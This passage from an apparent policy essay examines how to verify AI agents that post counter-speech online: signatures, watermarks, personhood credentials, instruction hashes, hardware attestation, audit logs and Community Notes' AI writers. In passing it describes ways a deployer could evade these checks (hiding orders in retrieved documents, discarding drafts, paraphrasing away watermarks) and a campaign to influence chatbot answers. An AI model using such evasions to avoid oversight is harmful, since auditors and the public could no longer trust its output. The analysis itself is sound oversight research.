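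It would be safer to let governments publish their case and answer people who ask, but not seek out their critics. They could still reject hateful views in speeches and advertisements, which would address the political theorist Corey Brettschneider's argument, discussed by Howard, that a state becomes complicit in such views if it stays silent about them. This exception would stop a health ministry's agent from replying to false posts about vaccines, which is a real drawback, though an independent charity could reply instead.

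Banning all unsolicited machine argument would mean that no one has to decide which causes are good. On present evidence, it would also give up little, because the best results come from conversations that people agreed to have. But a ban would not stop covert campaigns, whose operators already break platforms' rules, or keep chatbots' answers to users' questions neutral. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Israel Funds AI Chatbot Manipulation Campaign to Influence Gaza War Narratives* (2026), Israel's government paid the firm Clock Tower X $46.5 million for a campaign that published hundreds of articles to influence what chatbots say about the Gaza war. People who ask a chatbot for its view could receive the campaign's message without knowing it.

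The main objection to a permanent ban is that a future agent might prevent violence. A platform could therefore prohibit unsolicited machine replies by default but allow small, independently reviewed trials. If labelled replies reduced harm in a trial, the platform could admit that kind of agent under equal rules. This puts the burden of proof on the deployer, which is reasonable because the people it contacts did not ask for its help. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* warns that others could repurpose personalised counter-speech for deceptive or political persuasion at scale, which is another reason for caution.

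### Helping people write their own replies

Many researchers prefer a middle position, in which AI helps people write counter-speech and people decide what to post. Rieger and Haim call this the "augmentation model" and consider it the most promising use of AI in this field. They think the evidence does not yet support the hopes for full automation. Obermaier and colleagues likewise want a "machine in the loop" that supports people's judgement instead of replacing it.

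Schmidt and Koch built a browser extension on this principle. Users have to enter an idea or some wording of their own before a language model offers three drafts, which they can edit. The ten participants each answered three hateful posts by hand and then again with the tool. Other participants gave the assisted replies higher average ratings for empathy, non-toxicity, relevance, specificity and persuasiveness. Since everyone used the tool second, practice may explain some of the improvement.

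The average reply took 3.88 minutes with the tool, 54% longer than without it. This slowness helps to preserve equality of voice, because the number of replies still depends on how many people are willing to spend four minutes writing one. The tool can also work against what its users want to say. Some participants wanted to express anger, but the model's output favoured empathy, and its instructions ranked the built-in guidelines above what the user had written. A woman who answers a racist attack on herself may have good reason to be angry, and a tool that softens her reply changes what she is saying.

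A tool designed for speed would have a more serious weakness. If approving a draft takes five seconds, one volunteer can post 720 replies an hour. A charity with 500 such volunteers would have something close to an automated agent, with a human name on every message. Readers could correctly infer that 500 people object, but not that each had worked out their own reasons. Obermaier and colleagues warn that people may accept AI suggestions without much thought, and that mass-produced replies may lose their effect or even backfire if they seem inauthentic. They also ask how much AI help should require a label, but don't have an answer yet.

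One test is whether the person could defend the reply in their own words if somebody answered it. Schmidt and Koch's requirement that users contribute something first makes this more likely. An organisation supplying the tool could also limit each person's daily replies, ask volunteers to mention the tool in their profiles, and avoid giving the same argument to several people in one thread. These limits would leave most hateful posts unanswered, and better tools may not bring in many more volunteers. Some of Schmidt and Koch's participants doubted they would write counter-speech at all outside the study.

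## How compliance with these norms could be verified

Refugee Aid could promise accurate figures, a labelled account and one reply per person, but outsiders would have to trust that it kept these promises. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure of purpose can mislead because it depends on what the deployer reports, so they want such disclosures to be binding and auditable. This requires someone other than the deployer to be able to check each promise.

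| Claim | Who could check it | Evidence | What a dishonest deployer could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| This account is a machine | The platform | Registration as a bot | Run other accounts that pose as people |
| Refugee Aid runs it | The platform or a registrar | A digital signature and proof of the charity's identity | Act for a funder it does not name |
| These are its instructions | A technical auditor | A published hash and hardware attestation | Hide orders in the documents the agent reads |
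| Its statements are accurate | Fact-checkers | A random sample of replies | Mislead with true statements |
| It does not manipulate | Nobody, until people agree on a measure | Transcripts, rejected drafts and experiments | Pick a definition that it passes |
| It stays within its limits | The platform or an auditor | A count of every contact and every request to stop | Continue from unregistered accounts |

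### Signed accounts

A digital signature shows who controls an account. A charity generates two linked numbers, a private key it keeps secret and a public key it puts on its website. Software combines each message with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key. If a single word of the message changes afterwards, the check fails.

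The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, is applying this method to bots. Under its draft standard *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a bot signs its requests to a website, and the website looks up the bot's public keys at a known address. A related IETF draft describes an "agent card" that lists an agent's identity, purpose, keys and expected rate of requests. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of such technologies, describes credentials that tie an agent to the person or organisation that owns it.

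A platform could require such a card before letting an agent post, and show the operator's name beside every reply. It would have to verify the operator's identity, because anyone can generate a key and claim it belongs to Refugee Aid. Even then, the signature would identify only whoever holds the key, not a ministry that secretly paid for the agent.

Platforms can also label an account as AI without disclosing who runs it. X's public data identify the AI accounts that write Community Notes, but *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of data up to March 2026 by the R Street Institute, a think tank, found that X had not published who ran them. In May, Indicator called the accounts anonymous and wrote that power over fact-checking was passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". By October, DiResta (2026) was reporting in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that X itself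 ran the six accounts that dominated the programme.

### Machines that do not register

A platform can look for marks in the content to find agents whose deployers would rather stay hidden. A company that generates a picture can attach signed metadata recording which system made it, but text loses its metadata when somebody copies it into a post, because copying transfers only the characters.

A watermark survives copying because it is in the choice of words. In one method, a secret key splits the possible next words into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. Someone with the key can count how many words came from the favoured halves. Suppose the model picks favoured words 60% of the time, and a person without the key picks them 50% of the time. A model's reply of 50 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 200 characters of English, will contain 30 favoured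 tokens on average, but one in ten human replies of that length will contain at least that many by chance. At 500 tokens, fewer than one human text in 100,000 would reach the same proportion by chance.

The EU's Code of Practice on marking AI content, finalized in June 2026, accepts that no single technique is good enough. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) reports that signatories must combine at least two kinds of mark where necessary. But according to Freshfields, another law firm, they need not watermark text under 200 tokens, which covers most replies on social media. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes an early draft, which suggested that providers could log their output instead so that people could later check whether a text came from a particular system. Logging is optional in the final version. A deployer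 can also remove a watermark by having another model rewrite the text, or avoid it by running an open model that adds none.

X is testing software that automatically labels AI-generated posts. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the new labels will show how the author used AI and why X flagged the post, which should make them easier to dispute. Hutchinson warns that false positives could be a problem. They would be a serious problem for counter-speech, since a wrong label could discredit a volunteer who wrote her post without AI.

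Another approach is to let people prove that they are people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) describes a system in which an issuer, such as a tax office, gives each person at most one credential. The person's phone uses it to prove to a website that its owner holds a valid credential, without revealing which one. The website identifies the person by a pseudonym that works only there. Nobody can use the same credential to open a second verified account on that site, and neither the issuer nor the websites can link a person's pseudonyms to each other. The system relies on AI being unable to turn up somewhere in person or break modern cryptography.

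With such credentials, a deployer could not pose as fifty verified people unless fifty people lent it theirs. However, the credentials do not show who wrote a post. A charity's 500 volunteers could all be real people and still approve an AI draft every five seconds. Adler and colleagues mention limiting the number of posts per credential, which would slow the volunteers down. Adler and colleagues also warn about unequal access. Refugees without papers might be among the last people to get a credential, and without one they would look like bots, even in debates about refugees.

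### Instructions that cannot change unnoticed

A hash is a short code that software computes from a text. SHA-256, a common method, turns a text of any length into a 64-character code. Changing one comma produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two texts with the same code. Refugee Aid could publish the hash of its instructions on the day it starts its agent. An auditor who asks to see the instructions a year later can compute their hash and compare it with the published one. The charity could keep its methods for finding hateful posts secret but could not rewrite them undetected.

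The charity should add a long random string to the instructions before hashing them, or outsiders could work out a short instruction by testing guesses. It should also put every hash in a single dated public log. Otherwise it could publish hashes of ten sets of instructions and later reveal whichever set looked best. If xAI had kept such a log in July 2025, outsiders could have learned that Grok's instructions had changed before noticing a difference in its replies, though not what the change was.

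A hash cannot show that the agent is actually following those instructions. Hardware attestation can, if the agent runs in a "trusted execution environment", a part of a processor that is designed to keep even the computer's owner from altering what happens inside. It works in four steps:

1. The chip computes a hash of the software and instructions that it loads.
2. It signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in.
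3. The auditor checks with the manufacturer's public key that the signature came from a genuine chip.
4. The auditor compares the signed hash with the one that the deployer published.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) extends this to single replies. The chip signs one hash of the instructions, inputs, model and output, so an auditor can confirm that a particular reply came from that combination. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) observes that, besides giving instructions, an operator can steer replies by altering the model's internal activity, the odds of particular words or the filters on its output, and that people who see only the replies generally cannot tell which of these is responsible. It suggests that operators commit to all of these settings, sign a record of every change and let independent reviewers compare the settings with the declared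 policy.

A charity that rents its model from a large AI company can use little of this. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google and Amazon offer suitable hardware, but their services for running AI models do not provide attested replies, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such a feature. The technology is mature enough that companies could comply with a legal requirement for attested replies within two or three years. *AEX* (2026) proposes a weaker system that works with existing services but cannot show what code or model ran.

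A dishonest deployer could evade attestation by hiding an instruction in one of the documents the agent looks up, so auditors have to read those documents too. The deployer could also have the agent write sixteen replies under acceptable instructions and post only the most frightening one, which would still carry a valid signature. If the chip numbered every draft, auditors could tell from the gaps in the numbering that the deployer had discarded the other fifteen.

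### Logs, and whose words they contain

An auditor needs a complete record of what the agent posted. Each log entry can include the hash of the entry before it, so that altering an old entry changes every hash that follows. If the deployer publishes the latest hash each day, the auditor can detect later changes to the entries it covers. The deployer could still have left replies out from the start, so the auditor also has to compare the log with the posts on the platform.

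For public replies, the log need only contain the agent's text, its sources and a link to the post it answered. Private conversations are harder to check because the transcripts include the other person's messages, which may mention an illness or a crime. Wardle and colleagues want standards for transparency about prompts and transcripts, but also warn that large collections of transcripts endanger privacy. The charity could ask people before a chat begins whether auditors may read it. It could also remove names from the transcripts and let auditors see a random sample on a secure computer.

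People should also be able to have their conversations deleted, even though nobody can alter the log. The charity can allow this by chaining only the hashes and storing the transcripts separately, each with its own random string. When someone asks for deletion, the charity erases the transcript and the string. The remaining hash reveals nothing about the conversation, and the chain stays intact.

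No log will include accounts that the deployer is hiding. The platform has the best chance of finding them. In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from very large platforms to study systemic risks, as the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025) explain. RPC's *Enhanced access to platform data under new rules* (2026) dates the start of the scheme to 29 October 2025. Researchers must first consider whether publicly accessible data would be enough, according to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

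Researchers might ask, for example, whether thirty accounts that repeat Refugee Aid's arguments all log in from the same place. But they would have to connect the question to a systemic risk, and a small charity that breaks its own limit of one reply per person may not pose one. Researchers' access also covers only what the platform holds, which excludes the deployer's instructions and unused drafts.

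### What 300 clean replies prove

Suppose auditors draw 300 of an agent's million replies at random, check every claim and find nothing false. If *p* is the true share of replies that contain a false claim, the probability of drawing 300 without one is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% when *p* is 1%. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true share is below about 1%, which still allows up to about 10,000 replies with false claims.

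If auditors find no bad replies in a sample of *n*, the 95% upper limit on the share of bad replies is roughly 3/*n*. Lowering that limit to 0.1%, or 1,000 bad replies in a million, takes a sample of about 3,000 with no bad replies. At ten minutes a reply, that is 500 hours of work. If the auditors find one bad reply among the original 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%, or almost 16,000 in a million.

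The calculation assumes that the deployer has no influence over the draw. The deployer should therefore have to publish the hash of its log before the auditors pick the numbers of the replies they will read.

A random sample can miss errors that mostly affect one group of people. Suppose an agent posts a million replies, 2% of them to a forum whose dialect it misreads, and 30% of those are wrong. That makes 6,000 bad replies, but they are only 0.6% of the total, so about one in six random audits of 300 replies would find none of them. Auditors who checked just ten replies from that forum would have a 97% chance of finding at least one, so they should sample each community separately.

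Auditors can miss bad replies. If they recognise only half of the ones they read, finding none in a sample of 300 puts the upper limit on the true rate at 2% instead of 1%.

Automated fact-checkers can read all million replies, but they miss things that people would catch. Bobek and colleagues cite a 2023 test in which a language model was about 69% accurate. Models have improved greatly since then, but some obstacles lie outside the model. DiResta, who studies election rumours, built an AI that drafts Community Notes about the 2026 US midterms. She found that state and local government websites often block automated visitors, so her bot could not read corrections that any voter could. For a new rumour, there may be nothing to read until somebody investigates. A checker that takes claims one at a time would also pass the reply saying that refugees receive €450, because the rent payment that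 the reply leaves out is not a claim. If the checker runs on the same model as the agent, it may well share the agent's mistakes.

The best use of such software is to sort replies for people to check. Suppose it flags 20,000 of the million as doubtful. People check 300 of these and find that half are wrong, which implies about 10,000 bad replies. They also check 300 of the 980,000 that the software passed and find nothing wrong. Up to 1% of the 980,000, or 9,800 replies, could still be bad. The software has found thousands of errors to correct, but almost as many could remain undetected as after the simple audit.

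### Why manipulation is harder to audit

Sampling works for accuracy because different auditors who look up the benefit rate will find the same figure. They have no similar way to settle whether a reply is manipulative. Suppose 60 of the 300 replies accurately warn people that they could lose their job over a hateful post. An auditor who follows Renzo's account might call all 60 manipulative, a rate of 20%, because they give people the wrong kind of reason to delete a post. An auditor who looks only for hidden influence would find none and certify a rate below 1%. Reading 3,000 replies would make both results more precise but wouldn't bring them closer.

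Auditors also can't detect some manipulation from the text alone. On Klenk's account, whether a long reply is manipulative depends on how the deployer chose its length. Auditors could learn that only from records of how the deployer tested and chose its drafts.

A deployer could instead promise to avoid specific practices, such as inventing witnesses or making threats. Two auditors would independently classify the same replies before counting violations, and any rule they often disagreed on would need rewriting. A rule against inventing witnesses would probably pass this test, but one against "disproportionate appeals to guilt" might never pass. Researchers could also compare the agent's influence with that of deliberative polls, as DeliberationBench does. If the agent passed all these checks, its deployer could honestly claim only that it had avoided the listed practices.

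### Approval by people who usually disagree

An audit finds bad replies after people have read them. Community Notes works the other way round, because a note stays hidden from ordinary users until raters with different viewpoints have found it helpful. The algorithm predicts each rating from four quantities:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

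The algorithm chooses the values that best fit all the ratings and displays notes whose helpfulness scores are high enough. Suppose 80 left-leaning and 20 right-leaning people rate two notes. Everyone on the left and nobody on the right likes the first note, while 70% of each side likes the second. The first note would win a simple vote by 80 to 70. The algorithm attributes most of the first note's support to shared viewpoint and gives the second the higher helpfulness score.

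Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, describe how AI has taken part in the programme since September 2025 in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. A new AI writer has to pass a test on its 50 most recent trial notes. At least 95% must contain working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and a model must predict that raters will find enough of them relevant and free of opinion. After that, the number of notes it may publish depends on its hit rate, roughly the share of its notes that raters found helpful minus the share they found unhelpful. A rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day and 20% allows 500. Raters see that an AI wrote the note.

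By June 2026, X's own AI writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of displayed notes, while using only 22% of the ratings. Of the posts with a displayed note, 42% had notes proposed only by AI and 30% had notes proposed only by people. The number of notes displayed each day, written by people and AI combined, rose by 86% in the year after AI writers joined.

Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) provides evidence from outside the company, though they too were testing their own software. From November 2025 to January 2026, their AI published 1,614 notes, which they compared with 1,332 human notes using 108,169 ratings. On average, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated the AI's notes helpful more often than the human ones. The difference was about ten percentage points among centrists and shrank towards the extremes, especially on the right. Yet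 X displayed 13.1% of the AI's notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones, probably because the AI often had to wait until users had flagged a post, and late notes collect fewer ratings.

Raters' approval does not establish that a note is accurate. X's automated writer drafts up to three notes with each of two models, one of which was trained on past ratings, and keeps the notes it predicts raters will rate highest. This procedure could come to favour notes that merely sound fair. X has added safeguards, including a step that compares screenshots of the sources with the post, and the writer can also stop without writing a note if it finds too little evidence. But most raters, like other readers, do not have time to trace every source.

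Good notes can also fail. DiResta describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press and law enforcement disputed it and fact-checkers quickly wrote it up, but none of the proposed notes, whether by people or by AI, won enough support across viewpoints. Raters can also block notes deliberately. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in simulations that a coordinated 5% to 20% of raters could suppress the helpful notes they targeted. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identified five accounts that worked together during the 2024 British election and voted against 97% of the corrective notes on posts they wanted to protect. An unusually high share of those notes disappeared, though it is hard to know how many would have disappeared anyway.

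A deployer could submit its replies to a similar panel before posting them. This would work better for factual corrections than for replies to insults, because raters who dislike refugees could veto every reply defending refugees. It would also be slow. The R Street Institute found that the median time to a verdict was six hours for AI notes that got one, which is far too long when a crowd is gathering outside a hostel.

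Above all, a panel would limit volume. In the R Street Institute's data, raters submitted 304 ratings for every AI note that X displayed. At that rate, a million approved replies would need 304 million ratings, more than eight times the 35.5 million in the whole dataset. This limit is an advantage for anyone worried about one deployer flooding public debate, because the agent could post only as often as people of different views were willing to read its drafts.

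### When only some deployers submit

Refugee Aid can sign, log and attest everything it posts, but an operator with thirty false accounts does none of this. Openness also makes the honest deployer less persuasive, since the chatbot that revealed its purpose and instructions lost about half of its influence. Anyone who cares only about persuading people therefore has good reason to avoid the verification system.

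If only people can get personhood credentials, readers can use one to identify an account as a person's even when few people have them. But a missing credential is weak evidence of a bot until nearly everybody has one. Suppose a debate includes 900 accounts that belong to people and 100 covert bots. If 5% of the people have credentials, bots make up 10.5% of the accounts without one, hardly more than their 10% share of all accounts. If 95% have them, bots make up 69% of the accounts without one. The other 45 accounts belong to real people, who are treated most unfairly at this stage because everyone now has good reason to suspect them.

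Labels on registered agents have a similar weakness. If only 20 of 100 bots register, readers may assume that the other 80 are people because they have no label. A platform can reduce this problem by requiring every automated account to register. It could then remove a bot for being unregistered, without judging its cause or proving its claims false, but the platform would still have to find the bot.

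A reader can learn little from a few verified accounts about how many people oppose asylum, because the answer depends on all the other accounts. But to find out whether refugees get more than pensioners, the reader needs only one reply they have reason to trust, however many bots post false claims elsewhere in the thread.
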